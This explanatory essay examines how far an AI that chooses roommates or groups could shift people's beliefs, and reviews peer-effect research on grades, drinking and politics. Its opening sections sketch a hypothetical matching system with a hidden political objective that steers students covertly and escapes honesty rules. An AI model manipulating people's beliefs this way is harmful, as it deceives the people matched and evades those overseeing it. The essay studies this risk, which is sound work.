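# How much influence over beliefs an AI that chooses who meets whom would hold

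## What would it mean for an AI to choose who meets whom?

A matching system is any AI or algorithm that decides, or strongly steers, which people meet. Some universities use one to assign roommates. Missouri State University's *MIS and Residence Life launch new roommate matching algorithm* (2014) describes such a program. Nearly 4,000 students applied to live on campus each fall, and nearly half named somebody they wanted to live with. For the rest, the program compared answers to a list of lifestyle questions and picked the roommate with the best compatibility score in the student's preferred building.

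Suppose that someone at such a university gives the program a second aim, to move students' politics. The change to the code could be small. Where the program used to rank each possible roommate *j* for student *i* by a compatibility score C(i, j), it now ranks them by

C(i, j) + λ × P(i, j)

Here P(i, j) is a forecast of how far living with *j* would shift *i*'s views in the wanted direction, and λ is the weight on the second aim. If λ is zero, the program works as before. If λ is small, the forecast only decides between candidates who are about equally compatible. For example, if a dozen candidates all go to bed at eleven and dislike noise, the student gets the one who will probably shift their views furthest that way. Students still get roommates about as compatible as before, and the housing office doesn't lie to them or send them messages. The roommates do any persuading themselves,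 without knowing that they are serving a plan.

The political aim is hypothetical, and housing offices can use AI for far more modest tasks. At Sacramento State, staff use it to improve their e-mails and look up student information, according to Campus Technology's *How AI Is Transforming Student Housing Operations at Sacramento State* (2026). But universities do already assign rooms for social reasons. In 2018 Duke University stopped letting first-year students pick their roommates and began assigning them largely at random. Officials wanted to counter a trend of students choosing peers with similar perspectives and backgrounds, often through social media before they arrived, as Times Higher Education's *Top US university bars freshers from selecting room-mates* (2018) reported. Albuja, Gaither and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Intergroup Contact Theory Through a Natural Experiment*, list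 New York University, Tufts and Colgate among the universities with similar policies. Duke announced its policy openly, and its goal was for students to meet a wider range of people, not to promote a particular opinion. An AI with a political goal would also act by assigning roommates, and studies of people whom institutions have grouped at random give some idea of how much influence this could have.

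### The levers of a matching system

The most obvious way to choose who meets whom is to introduce people, and ordinary arrangements can do this. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of research on social networks, cites evidence that the layout of streets, dormitory halls and even seats in a legislature can affect who forms a tie with whom. A housing program can also keep two students apart by giving them rooms at opposite ends of the campus. This is harder to notice, because people don't know which potential friends they never met.

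A matching system may also control how long people stay together. This matters most when it pairs people who differ, since McPherson and colleagues report that ties between dissimilar people dissolve at a higher rate. At Duke University, the hall that a student is assigned before their first day also limits their choice of roommate in the second year. Duke's *2025-2026 Housing Process* requires students to live on campus for three years. Each first-year hall feeds into a "quad", a group of residences for older students, and sophomores must live in that quad with a roommate linked to the same quad, unless a committee grants an appeal.

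Finally, an AI can give some people more contact than others. A program could place one persuasive student in a crowded suite and on several project teams, while giving another a single room at the end of a corridor. The gap can be much wider online, where a system can suggest one person to thousands of others.

These levers differ from the better-known ways in which an AI might influence people. One is writing messages. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* discusses the version that worries many researchers, in which companies use personal information to tailor each message to its reader. Another is ranking posts, which selects the statements people see, often from strangers they will never talk to. Software that recommends people to connect with, however, counts as a matching system. An AI can also pose as a person and take the place of a human companion. In matching,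 the companions are real and say what they actually think, so a rule that AI must tell the truth or identify itself as AI would not restrict matching.

People have always done something similar. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) describes work by Nir Halevy and colleagues on "social brokering", which covers introductions, gossip and advice about relationships. A matching system, as the term is used here, only makes or prevents introductions.

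### Why likeness between friends proves little

Friends are very alike, but their likeness doesn't show how strongly they shape each other's beliefs, because it has several possible causes. One is homophily, the tendency to befriend people who already resemble us, a usage that goes back to a 1954 study by Lazarsfeld and Merton. McPherson and colleagues found this pattern in marriage, friendship, work and who appears together in public. They concluded that in politics, people's selection of like-minded company almost certainly outweighs that company's influence on them. Some of the likeness may also be imaginary, since people tend to assume that their friends agree with them and leave disagreements undiscussed.

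A matching system could exploit peer effects, which are changes in one person's behavior or beliefs caused by another person's traits or behavior. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, uses invented students to show how easily an observer can mistake something else for a peer effect. Pat and Lee are former competitive runners who become friends because each has an injury and can no longer run. Pat gains weight over the following months, and later Lee does too. To an observer who doesn't know about the injuries, Pat's weight gain would seem to have spread to Lee, but the injuries led to both the friendship and the weight gain. Cam and Sam move to a neighborhood where fast food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam gains weight quickly and Sam does later, both because of their shared surroundings. An observer could make the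 same mistakes about political beliefs, since two students may become friends at a protest or live through the same campus dispute.

Researchers have tried to remove these causes by statistical adjustment, and Ogburn explains why this seldom succeeds. They would have to measure every trait that affects both the outcome and whether people become friends, how close they are or how long they stay friends. For most outcomes, nobody can even list those traits. One shortcut is to adjust for how alike the friends were at an earlier date. But Pat and Lee might weigh the same in September and still be heading in the same direction because of the injuries. Another shortcut relies on one-sided friendships. The assumption is that if Pat names Lee as a friend but Lee does not name Pat, Lee should influence Pat more than the reverse, while mere resemblance should be equal in both directions. But resemblance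 can also be lopsided. Lee may be the closest match Pat can find, while Lee has a closer match in a support group for injured runners. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that, in general, researchers cannot use observational data to separate homophily, influence and the direct effect of people's own traits without strong assumptions.

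### What assignment by lot solves

Random assignment means placing people together by lot, so if they are alike later, it can't be because they chose each other. If the housing office draws Pat's roommate from a hat, Pat is no more likely than anyone else to get an injured runner. Gomez and Pietryka (2025), in *Parents, Peers and Political Participation*, give the example of wealth. Wealthy people vote more often and tend to have wealthy friends, but a lottery gives a wealthy student no better chance of a wealthy roommate. If roommates still end up more alike than chance would make them, something that happened after the draw must have caused it.

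Duke's change of policy allows a rough comparison between chosen and assigned roommates. Albuja and colleagues found that, in the last class allowed to choose, students who picked a roommate of another race reported many more friends of other races than students who picked a roommate of their own race. Among classmates who let the university choose, the roommate's race made no detectable difference. The next year, when everyone had to accept an assigned roommate, there was a smaller gap. Selection probably explains part of the large gap among students who chose, because those who already had racially mixed friendships may have been more inclined to pick a roommate of another race.

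Even when a lottery assigns roommates, their shared surroundings can make them alike, since they walk past the same posters and hear from the same campaigns. At Florida State University, where Gomez and Pietryka studied voting, students chose a hall and a type of suite, then received a roommate who had made the same choices. The researchers therefore compared real roommates with imaginary pairs, made by reshuffling students of the same gender, hall and suite type. They also compared the earlier voting of roommates' parents, which the room assignment could not have affected, and found it no more alike than chance would predict.

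Assignments described as random can also be only partly random. Duke's process takes common interests and personal preferences into account, though not racial diversity, according to Duke Today's *Unlikely Roommates, Surprise Friendships* (2024). Duke University's *Roommates* mentions study habits, noise tolerance and sleep schedules. If early risers lean one way politically, roommates matched on sleep will agree slightly more than strangers from the first day. Researchers who know which answers were used in the matching can adjust for this. Random assignment solves most of the selection problem, and careful comparison within the same hall deals with much of the rest.

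### Reading the size of an effect

Studies of assigned companions measure different things, such as grades, drinks per week or answers on a political scale. Researchers often compare them by converting the results into standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how widely an outcome varies between people. Suppose exam marks average 70, with an SD of 10. If the marks follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students score between 60 and 80. A roommate who raises a student's mark by one point then has an effect of 0.1 SD, which would move a student from the middle of the class past about four in every hundred classmates. An effect of 0.5 SD, or five points, would move the same student past about nineteen. The SD depends on the group, so where nearly everybody agrees, the SD is small and a slight change of opinion looks large when measured in SDs.

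The figure also depends on which pairs it covers. The effect of placement is an average over everyone who is put together, whether or not a relationship follows, while the effect of friendship is an average over only the pairs who became friends because they were put together. Suppose that among 100 pairs of roommates, 30 become friends who would otherwise have remained strangers. If each friendship shifts a student's views by 0.3 SD and roommates in the other 70 pairs don't influence each other, the effect of placement is 30% of 0.3 SD, or 0.09 SD.

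Researchers can run this calculation backward to estimate the effect of friendship, dividing the effect of placement by the extra share of pairs who became friends. This works only if placement acts through friendship alone. Roommates who never become friends may still copy each other's habits or come to dislike each other's opinions, which would make the estimate for friends wrong. The effect of placement is usually the better measure for judging a matching system, because the system assigns the rooms and the students decide whether to become friends. The effect of friendship becomes relevant if an AI can predict which pairs will get along.

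### Three degrees of control

How much of this effect an AI could have depends on how free people are to refuse its matches. The weakest form is suggestion, in which the system proposes matches and people choose. Carleton University's *StarRez provides one stop solution for housing and residence life services* describes housing software of this kind, which students use to look for like-minded roommates and select their own rooms. A default match takes effect unless somebody asks for something else, like the matches that Missouri State's program made for students who had named no roommate. Under compulsion, people must take the match they get, apart from exceptions and appeals, as first-year students at Duke have had to since 2018.

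Evidence from compulsory assignment shows what happens when nearly everyone accepts the match, so it applies less directly to an AI that only suggests meetings. If only a third of people follow a suggestion, and they respond as everyone else would, the average effect is about a third as large. But the people who follow it may well respond differently. Homophily also affects how many people accept. Most people already want like-minded company, so many will probably refuse suggestions to meet political opponents. A default falls somewhere between compulsory assignment and suggestion, depending on how many people opt out.

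### What a bound is, and two forms of the question

A bound is a ceiling on how large the influence could be if certain assumptions hold. It is not a forecast that any AI will reach the ceiling. For a single placement, a simple starting point is

shift in views = b × (assigned companion's position − usual companion's position)

where *b* is the strength of the peer effect and the "usual companion" is the one the person would have had without the system. If *b* is 0.1, and the system supplies a roommate whose politics are 2 SD to the left of the usual one, the person moves 0.2 SD to the left. These numbers are only an illustration. A fair ceiling must also allow for longer exposure, for several companions at once and for an AI that forecasts which pairings work unusually well, because an average from a lottery can hide a few pairs with much larger effects.

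The question of influence has two forms, and their answers may differ greatly. The first is how far a system can shift one chosen person's beliefs. The system can use its best resources on that person, providing a persuasive roommate, sympathetic classmates and few contacts who disagree.

The other form of influence is how far a system can move a population's average. In a dormitory of double rooms, every student is exactly one other student's roommate, so giving one student a left-wing roommate means another student doesn't get that roommate. If each student moves the same fraction of the way toward the roommate's position, the leftward and rightward moves cancel out, and the average stays the same however the program arranges the pairs. To shift the average, the system needs people on one side to yield more easily than people on the other, or a few people to have far more contacts than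 the rest.

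## How is peer influence measured, and what does it do to grades and drinking?

The most influence a matching system could have depends on *b*, the strength of the peer effect. Many of the best estimates of *b* concern grades, which universities record for every student. A grade isn't a belief, but researchers who study politics or prejudice use the same methods and face the same problems, which are easiest to see with grades. Drinking is closer to a belief, because it depends partly on what a student enjoys and considers normal.

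### How Dartmouth shuffled its students

The university studies began with *Peer Effects with Random Assignment* (Sacerdote, 2001), which followed 1,589 students at Dartmouth, a highly selective college in New Hampshire. From 1993, its housing office assigned first-year students to rooms at random. Each student mailed in a slip saying whether they smoked, listened to music while studying, kept late hours and were more neat than messy. Staff sorted the slips into 32 piles by gender and answers, shuffled each pile by hand and put the piles in random order. They filled the first room from the first pile, the second from the second, and so on.

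This procedure is random only within a pile, so Sacerdote's analysis accounts for the pile each student came from. It also leaves out 135 students who had asked for a particular roommate. To check the lottery, Sacerdote compared roommates' math scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and found no relation. Roommates' scores were clearly related in some earlier classes, which Dartmouth had housed without a lottery. Only 3% of students changed roommates during the first year.

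### Two roommates, two equations

Sacerdote first compared roommates' grades with each other. For every extra point in a roommate's grade point average (GPA), which runs from 0 to 4, a student's own first-year GPA was 0.12 points higher. This figure isn't the peer effect, even though rooms were assigned by lottery. If Pat and Lee share a room and Lee's grades affect Pat's, then Pat's probably affect Lee's too, and the similarity between their grades mixes influence in both directions. Economists call this the reflection problem.

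Sacerdote's model has one equation for each roommate:

Pat's grades = δ + α × Pat's ability + β × Lee's ability + γ × Lee's grades + chance

Lee's grades = δ + α × Lee's ability + β × Pat's ability + γ × Pat's grades + chance

Here "ability" means an index of admission test scores and high school class rank, and δ is a constant. The effect of a student's own ability is α. The effect of the roommate's background is β, as when Lee already knows calculus and can explain it. The effect of what the roommate does now is γ, as when Pat studies harder because Lee's grades are good. Putting the second equation into the first removes Lee's grades and leaves

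Pat's grades = constant + [(α + γβ) / (1 − γ²)] × Pat's ability + [(β + γα) / (1 − γ²)] × Lee's ability + chance

The number in front of Lee's ability is the total effect of Lee's background on Pat's grades. Dividing by 1 − γ² accounts for feedback, in which Lee's grades raise Pat's, which raise Lee's again. For example, if α is 0.5, β is 0.05 and γ is 0.1, the total is about 0.10. Half of it comes directly from Lee's background and half through Lee's grades. A researcher who sees only the total can't separate these two effects without strong further assumptions.

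But the total still has a causal meaning. Lee's test scores date from before the two met, so Pat can't have affected them, and the lottery makes them unrelated to Pat's own ability. The total is also the useful number for judging a matching system, because a housing program has to choose roommates before they meet and can only use traits they already have.

### When the same thing happens to both

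Roommates' grades can also move together because of common shocks, meaning events or conditions that affect them both. Kremer and Levy (2003), in *Peer Effects and Alcohol Use Among College Students*, suggested that these might explain much of the similarity between roommates' grades at Dartmouth. Roommates may catch the flu in the same week, choose the same bad teaching assistant or lie awake in the same noisy room. Assigning roommates by lottery can't prevent such shocks, because they happen after the draw. *An Assessment of Health Behavior Peer Effects in Peking University Dormitories* had the same problem. Its roommates were assigned at random, so similarities in their health habits could come from influence or from their surroundings. Without data from before college, the researchers could only adjust for factors such as the building and its location.

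Sacerdote had tried to rule out common shocks in two ways. The link between roommates' grades remained after allowing for differences between dormitories, and it disappeared when Sacerdote paired each student with a random person from the same floor. Kremer and Levy replied that a shock can affect a single room. They also gave an example in which roommates behave alike without a shock or any lasting influence. Students who don't care whether they study or see a movie tonight toss a coin to decide. Roommates who share one toss always do the same thing, but each student has a 50% chance of studying, whoever the roommate is. An AI couldn't use this kind of similarity to influence students, because no choice of roommate would change the odds.

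Earlier traits help here too, since a flu outbreak in November can't change a test score from the year before. Researchers can also look for an event that changes one roommate's behavior more than the other's. A survey by Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin lists these "random shocks" and random peers among four main ways to identify peer effects. Barwick, Chen and colleagues used both in a study of phone apps at a Chinese university that assigned roommates at random. Their events were the release of a blockbuster video game and new limits on gaming by minors, which each affected some students more than others. When roommates' app use rose by 1 SD, a student's own use rose by 5.8%. A 1 SD increase in app use lowered a student's grades by about 0.36 SD.

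### What a strong roommate was worth

Sacerdote found that roommates' earlier traits had modest effects. Students whose roommate came from the top quarter of the ability index had first-year GPAs 0.06 points higher than students with a roommate from the middle half, or about 0.14 SD, given an SD of 0.43. After adjusting for the student's own ability, the estimate fell to 0.047 points, or 0.11 SD, and the statistical evidence weakened. A roommate from the bottom quarter did no measurable harm. The roommate's ability made no detectable difference when Sacerdote treated the index as a continuous scale instead of dividing it into quarters.

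The average also leaves out differences between kinds of pairs. The next table shows how far students' first-year GPA was above or below that of a middling student with a middling roommate.

| Student's own ability | Roommate in bottom quarter | Roommate in middle half | Roommate in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Middle half | +0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Top quarter | +0.15 | +0.16 | +0.24 |

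The weakest students did 0.17 points better with a top roommate than with a bottom one, a difference of about 0.4 SD and nearly three times the average effect. Roommates hardly affected students in the middle half. If these numbers were exact, a housing office could raise average grades by reassigning roommates. Sacerdote calculated that rearranging a room of two top students and a room of two bottom students into two mixed rooms would raise the four students' grades by a combined 0.14 points, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true gain could easily be zero.

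By senior year, the grades of former first-year roommates were no longer alike. The students' own ability index still predicted their grades about as well as in the first year. The influence may have worn off after most of the pairs split up. Kremer and Levy also raised the possibility that some of the early likeness came from shared illness or shared teachers rather than influence.

Roommates had a more visible effect on social life. About half of the students joined a fraternity, a sorority or a similar mixed house. A student whose first-year roommate joined one was about 8 percentage points more likely to join one too. This was true even though students couldn't join until their second year, when only 16% still lived with any of the same roommates. When both roommates joined, 27% of pairs chose the same house, compared with 5% expected by chance. Friends who decide together could produce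 that result, as in the example of the shared coin toss. In that case, a planner would know that the two would probably join the same house, but not which one.

The wider dormitory had more influence than the roommate on whether a student joined a house. If the share of dormmates who had drunk beer in high school was ten percentage points higher, a student was nearly three percentage points more likely to join. The roommate's beer drinking in high school made no detectable difference. The dormitory result is stronger evidence than the similarity in students' decisions to join, because the beer drinking came before the students met.

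Roommates had no detectable effect on each other's choice of major. Both students majored in the humanities in 13% of two-person rooms, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Students whose roommate majored in economics were no more likely to major in it themselves. Choosing a major affects a student's plans for years, so it is a bigger commitment than changing study habits or going to a party.

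### Peer effects that come from arithmetic

Angrist (2014), in *The perils of peer effects*, warned that many apparent peer effects are "vacuous" because they follow from how researchers calculate them. Suppose a researcher gives every student a random number, divides the students into groups and compares each student's number with their group's average. The relationship will always be one-for-one, because if one group's average is 10 points higher than another's, its members' numbers are also 10 points higher on average. It looks as if each group has pulled its members toward its average, although no student has influenced another.

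Leaving each student out of their own group's average avoids this result, but the estimate still only measures how alike the group's members are, for whatever reason. Using earlier traits is better, but Angrist found problems there too. Groups formed by lot tend to have very similar averages, which leaves little to compare and can bias the estimates. When groups differ systematically, error in test scores causes another problem. One student's score depends partly on luck, while good and bad luck mostly cancel out in the average of thirty students. The group average can therefore seem to predict a student's grades for reasons that have nothing to do with classmates.

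Even a lottery produces a small false effect, because students can't be their own partners. In a class of four with marks of 60, 70, 80 and 90, the best student draws a partner from three students whose marks average 70, while the worst draws from three whose marks average 80. Good students therefore tend to get slightly worse partners, which can hide a real peer effect or make it look negative.

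*Estimating Peer Effects among College Students* (Fairlie, Oliver and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment designed to avoid these problems. In introductory chemistry labs of up to 18 students at a large public university, students drew folded, numbered slips from a beaker on the first day, and those with the same number worked together for the whole term. This produced roughly 3,500 pairs over five years. Instructors graded partners separately and on an absolute scale, so students had no reason to compete for marks. The researchers also knew exactly who had worked with whom, which is harder to know in a class of thirty, where students can sit with friends who resemble them even if the class was formed by lot.

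The partner's ability made almost no difference. When a partner's earlier GPA was one point higher, the student's lab score was 0.009 SD lower, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from −0.06 to 0.04 SD. An extra point in the student's own earlier GPA was associated with a score 0.81 SD higher. Partners also didn't affect students' later outcomes, such as whether they majored in a science. The main exception was that weak partners seemed to lower the scores of weak and middling students.

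The researchers also compared partners' scores with each other, as Sacerdote had done with roommates' GPAs. Standard methods found no link. They then randomly picked one student from each pair as the subject, used the other only as the peer, and found a small positive link. In simulations, the new method detected peer effects when, and only when, the researchers had built them in. The link in the real labs may still partly reflect common shocks, such as a faulty instrument that spoiled both partners' results.

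Angrist concluded that the best research designs had "mostly uncovered little in the way of socially significant causal effects". The chemistry lab results support this for academic ability, as does the review of earlier roommate studies in Kremer and Levy's *Peer Effects and Alcohol Use among College Students* (2008). Most of those studies found no effect of roommates' academic background across all students. Some found effects in particular groups, but the groups differed between universities. In one study only women were affected, and in another only men. This inconsistency is a reason not to rely too much on the large gain for Dartmouth's weakest students.

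### Larger groups and longer stays

A single roommate or lab partner is only a small part of a student's company, and Sacerdote regarded the Dartmouth estimates as a lower bound on the combined effect of all of a student's peers. Carrell, Fullerton and West (2009) studied a case of nearly complete control over students' company at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns first-year students to groups of about 30, at random after allowing for a few demographic traits. Members of a group live in adjacent rooms, eat, study and play sports together, and have little chance to mix with anyone else. Fairlie and colleagues report that the study found large effects on grades, which varied with the student's ability. A later experiment at the academy, in which researchers designed the groups to help weaker students, was less successful. The large effects in the first study suggest that a matching system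 would gain much more influence from choosing a student's whole circle than from choosing one roommate.

Time together may matter as well. Cao, Zhou and Gao (2024), in *Heterogeneous peer effects of college roommates on academic performance*, followed 5,272 students at a Chinese university who lived four to a room, usually with the same roommates until graduation. The university assigned rooms without regard to grades or preferences. The researchers scored each room from 0 to 1 by how similar its members' grades were. For comparison, they shuffled students of the same year, gender and major among imaginary rooms a thousand times. Real rooms scored 0.549 on average and imaginary ones 0.496, a difference of nearly 11%. The difference tended to grow over the first five semesters but shrank in the fifth, perhaps because older students take different courses and spend more time elsewhere.

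Roommates' grades in one semester had a small effect on a student's grades in the next. If the roommates' average rose by 20 places in a class of 100, the student could expect to rise by one place the following semester. A similar rise in the student's own earlier grades would predict a rise of 16 places. Small effects can build up over four years, as the growing likeness between roommates' grades suggests. But the evidence is weaker than at Dartmouth. After the first semester, roommates' earlier grades came from a time when they already lived together, so common shocks could have affected them. The university also tried to house students from the same administrative unit together, and they may have shared teachers. Cao and colleagues didn't have test scores from before college to check that rooms were assigned at random.

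Zhang and Pu, in *It takes two shining lights to brighten the room*, found that randomly assigned roommates at one Chinese college affected first-year grades much more than earlier studies had suggested. Women benefited especially from having more than one roommate in the top quarter. Chinese roommates who share a single bedroom probably see more of each other than Americans who share a suite. Estimates of roommates' influence range from almost nothing to large, and it isn't clear how much of that range comes from culture, room size or chance.

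Some estimated peer effects may come from class assignments that weren't really random. *Peer Effects in Classrooms* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) examined a national survey of Chinese schools that many researchers had used. The principals of 66 schools said that they assigned seventh graders to classes at random, but all the subject teachers who answered the survey agreed in only 27 of those schools. When Xu and Zhu kept only those 27, the estimated peer effects shrank greatly. Standard checks for randomness had not reliably caught the problem.

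Some influence remained under the stricter test. Pupils' exam scores a year later were about 0.04 SD higher when the share of classmates with college-educated parents was ten percentage points higher. Pupils whose own parents had no degree gained about twice as much as the others. Xu and Zhu think this happens through friendship. Children of educated parents tend to befriend each other, and when a class has only a few of them, the other pupils may have little contact with them. When there are more, the other pupils have a better chance of befriending some of them.

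### A roommate who drank

Kremer and Levy found a much larger effect when they looked at roommates' habits instead of their ability. They studied a large state university in the American Midwest, where a lottery assigned roommates to some first-year students. At summer orientation, before most had met their roommates, students reported what they had done in the past year. About 15% had drunk alcohol frequently and 53% occasionally. Men whose roommate had drunk frequently or occasionally ended up with a GPA about 0.27 points lower than men whose roommate hadn't drunk. A 50-point drop in a student's own SAT score would predict a similar difference in GPA. Women's grades were unaffected.

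Among men with nondrinking roommates, the middle half had GPAs between 2.90 and 3.49, which suggests an SD of about 0.45. The loss would then be about 0.6 SD, or four times the benefit of having a top-quarter roommate at Dartmouth. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 456 men, and the true loss from rooming with an occasional drinker could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.46 points. By contrast, roommates' high school grades, test scores, income and parental education had no detectable effect on GPA at the same university.

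A few men seem to account for most of the drop in grades. At the 10th percentile, men with a drinking roommate had grades about half a point lower than men with a nondrinking one. At the 90th percentile, the difference was much smaller and might have been due to chance. Kremer and Levy suggest that most men were hardly affected but some were badly affected, possibly because they were more vulnerable to addiction. An AI that could tell in advance who was vulnerable could do those men far more harm than one would expect from the average effect.

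The effect also lasted after the roommates separated. Among men who started in 1997, those with a roommate who drank frequently had a GPA 0.18 points lower in the first year and 0.43 points lower in the second. The difference between the two years could be chance, but the second-year loss itself probably wasn't. By then only 17% of students still lived with the same roommate, so if the roommate had simply been noisy, most of the harm should have ended. Kremer and Levy think the roommate more likely changed what the student wanted. In later surveys with other colleagues, they found that students assigned a roommate who drank also drank more themselves, and that the effect was as strong in the senior year as in the first.

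A roommate's influence may have continued through new friends. A roommate who joins a fraternity can introduce a student to people who drink more than the roommate ever did. About 21% of men with a roommate who had been a frequent drinker joined a fraternity, against 16% of men whose roommate hadn't drunk at all, but with so few men this difference might be chance. If influence does spread this way, a matching system would only have to make the first introduction, and the student's own choices would lead to the later ones.

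Kremer and Levy couldn't be certain that alcohol was responsible. Students who drink in high school may also be louder or more sociable, and those traits, rather than the drinking, may affect their roommates. The cause matters for a university that wants to reduce drinking, but less for a matching system, which could use any trait that predicts the effect, whether or not it is the cause.

Men at the same university who chose their roommates did not have lower grades when the roommate had drunk in high school. This is surprising because choice usually makes peer effects look too large. The friends may have influenced each other before college, in which case their high school grades and test scores would already reflect any harm. Studies of chosen companions can therefore underestimate influence as well as overestimate it.

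### Drinkers and nondrinkers

Several studies suggest that peers strengthen existing habits more than they create new ones. In *Peer Effects in Drug Use and Sex Among College Students*, Duncan, Boisjoly and colleagues (2005) studied 279 men and 435 women with randomly assigned roommates. Men who had binge drunk in high school drank much more in college if their roommate had done so too. Women showed no such effect, and students who had not binge drunk in high school seemed unaffected by a roommate who had. Guo and colleagues estimated that having a roommate who drank added about 0.4 binges a month, and about twice that among students who already drank.

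The grade results in Kremer and Levy's study partly fit this pattern. Among men who had drunk frequently in high school, having a roommate who had also drunk frequently lowered GPA by about a full point, compared with having a nondrinking roommate. This group contained only 75 men, and in an analysis of the whole sample the estimated loss was about two thirds of a point. At Dartmouth, too, roommates had a modest effect on whether students joined a house, but roommates who both joined were five times as likely as chance would predict to choose the same one.

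In Kremer and Levy's data, men who hadn't drunk in high school also lost about 0.45 points if their roommate drank occasionally. They seemed to lose less with a frequent drinker, though the estimates are too rough to be sure. Perhaps a nondrinker will join a moderate roommate for a beer but avoid a heavy drinker. If so, someone who wanted to change a person's habits might do better with a companion who is only a little different. Eisenberg, Golberstein and Whitlock (2014), in *Peer effects on risky behaviors*, found that roommates' binge drinking affected both men and women, whether or not they had drunk before. This contradicts the earlier finding that only men who already binged responded. Existing drinkers probably respond more strongly, but the evidence doesn't support a rule that only they respond.

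The pattern doesn't extend to grades either. At Dartmouth, students in the bottom quarter gained most from a top roommate, and in the Chinese schools, pupils without educated parents gained most from classmates whose parents were educated. Help with calculus is most useful to students who are bad at it, while an invitation to drink appeals most to those who already like drinking. Political opinions might follow either pattern, depending on whether a roommate gives people new information or makes them more comfortable with what they already think.

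Most risky habits don't seem to spread between roommates. Duncan and colleagues found no such effect on marijuana use or sexual behavior. Eisenberg and colleagues found little evidence that illicit drug use, gambling, having several sexual partners, self-injury or suicidal thoughts spread. They found only tentative evidence for smoking, where having a roommate who smokes may make men more likely to smoke and women less likely. Binge drinking may be the exception because it is common, usually sociable and legal for older students. A planner couldn't assume that students would pass a habit on to their roommates just because they had it.

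Friendship may also affect how much peers influence each other. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* describes a study of first-year roommates in which binge drinking spread more between self-described best friends than between non-friends. But Eisenberg and colleagues found that students' earlier risky habits predicted how close they became, so part of this difference could arise because similar students are more likely to become friends. This makes the study weaker evidence that an AI should look for pairs who will get along.

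If drinkers do respond more strongly to other drinkers, a housing office can change average GPA without changing who attends the university. Kremer and Levy worked through an example with two men who drink frequently and two who don't drink. If the drinkers share a room, each loses 0.99 points of GPA and the nondrinkers lose nothing, for an average loss of about 0.50. If each drinker lives with a nondrinker instead, the drinkers lose nothing and the nondrinkers lose 0.27 points each, for an average loss of about 0.14. The first arrangement leaves average GPA 0.36 points lower. That figure depends heavily on the 75 men who drank frequently in high school, so the real difference could be much smaller. Universities that offer alcohol-free halls may already be moving toward the first arrangement unintentionally, because students who don't want to drink move out and leave the drinkers with each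 other.

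## How far do assigned companions change political views and voting?

A planner with political aims would want to know whether opinions and votes spread between companions the way drinking sometimes does. Researchers have studied roommates, students who spent one week in the same group and politicians who sit side by side. They have also followed people who spent years at a new college, in a different school or in another state. Some of these people were matched by lottery, others by alphabetical order or a questionnaire. Many of those with the longest exposure had chosen the place themselves.

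### A year with a roommate who disagrees

Strother, Piston and colleagues (2021) surveyed first-year students at two large American universities at the start of the year and again seven months later. More than 1,600 students answered both surveys and had a roommate who answered at least one. Each time, students placed their own politics on a scale from far left to far right.

According to TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each other's political ideology*, only 24% of students changed ideological category over the year, and their changes were minor. Students with a more conservative or more liberal roommate tended to shift slightly in that direction. The effect seemed strongest among conservatives.

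Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates' political views* reports that more than three quarters of students whose roommate had a different political alignment gave the same answer about their own both times they were asked, about the same share as among all students. Having a roommate who disagreed therefore doesn't seem to have made students much more likely to change, and probably mainly affected which way the few who changed moved. The categories are broad, though, so a student could go from mildly to firmly liberal without the data showing it.

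The study also found no general drift to the left, although many American conservatives accuse universities of causing one. The share of students who called themselves liberal or far left fell from 47% to 44%, and the share calling themselves conservative or far right rose from 18% to 19%. Roommates may still have influenced each other, because the average doesn't change when two people move equally toward each other.

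These universities matched roommates on their answers to housing questionnaires about habits and preferences, rather than purely by lottery. The researchers asked about politics at the start of the year, so they could account for roommates who already agreed. But they couldn't rule out that students with similar habits were already moving in the same political direction. Strother told PsyPost (*College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time*, 2021) that the study covers only the first year of college and that its data come from 2009 and 2010, so things may have changed since.

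An earlier study, in which room assignment was truly random, found even less influence. For his doctoral dissertation, David Nickerson (2005) surveyed roommates at a private college at the beginning and end of a year. Students' opinions at the start were by far the best predictor of their opinions at the end. Of the many political questions he asked, he found a roommate effect on only two, about President George W. Bush and gay people. With so many questions, one or two effects can appear by chance. *Neither influence nor selection*, which examined how political orientation and social ties changed together in the NetSense and NetHealth projects, concluded that people neither adopted their contacts' politics nor chose contacts by their politics.

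### One week in a group of sixteen

In August 2013, Sciences Po, a French university specializing in politics and social science, put its new students into groups of about 16 for the week before classes. The groups played games and toured Paris but did nothing academic or political, and the university dissolved them when the week ended. Staff formed the groups by going down the alphabetical list of surnames, which works like a lottery unless surnames are related to politics. Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2025), in *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, tested this by shuffling the students among groups 300 times. Before university, members of the real groups had been no more alike in their politics than members of the shuffled ones.

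The following March, the researchers asked students to place themselves on a scale from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), to say where they had stood before university and to name up to ten friends. About two thirds of the 800 students in the year completed the survey. The main analysis compares all 52,326 possible pairs among 324 of them. That total is a little misleading, since each student appears in 323 pairs and only about 1,000 pairs had shared a group.

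For each pair of students, the researchers calculated the gap between their positions on the ten-point scale, so a student at 4 and a student at 7 have a gap of 3. Over the first six months at university, the average gap in the whole sample shrank from 2.19 to 1.93 points. It shrank by a further 0.16 points, or 0.11 standard deviations of the gap, between students who had shared a group. If both students in a pair contributed equally to that further change, each moved by 0.08 points.

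The week had a much larger effect on friendship. Sharing a group made two students 17 percentage points more likely to be friends in March, when fewer than 2% of all pairs were friends. According to the supplement to the study by Algan, Dalvit and colleagues, living in the same postal district raised the chance of friendship by only about 1.5 points, and enrolling in the same special degree program raised it by nearly 14. The single week had a larger effect than either, at a time when hardly anyone had friends yet. Finding out that a person exists and might be worth talking to is a large part of the effort of making a friend, as Marmaros and Sacerdote argued in an earlier study, and a matching system removes that effort.

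To estimate the effect of friendship, Algan and colleagues then divided the reduction in the gap by the extra share of pairs who became friends:

0.158 / 0.165 = 0.96 points

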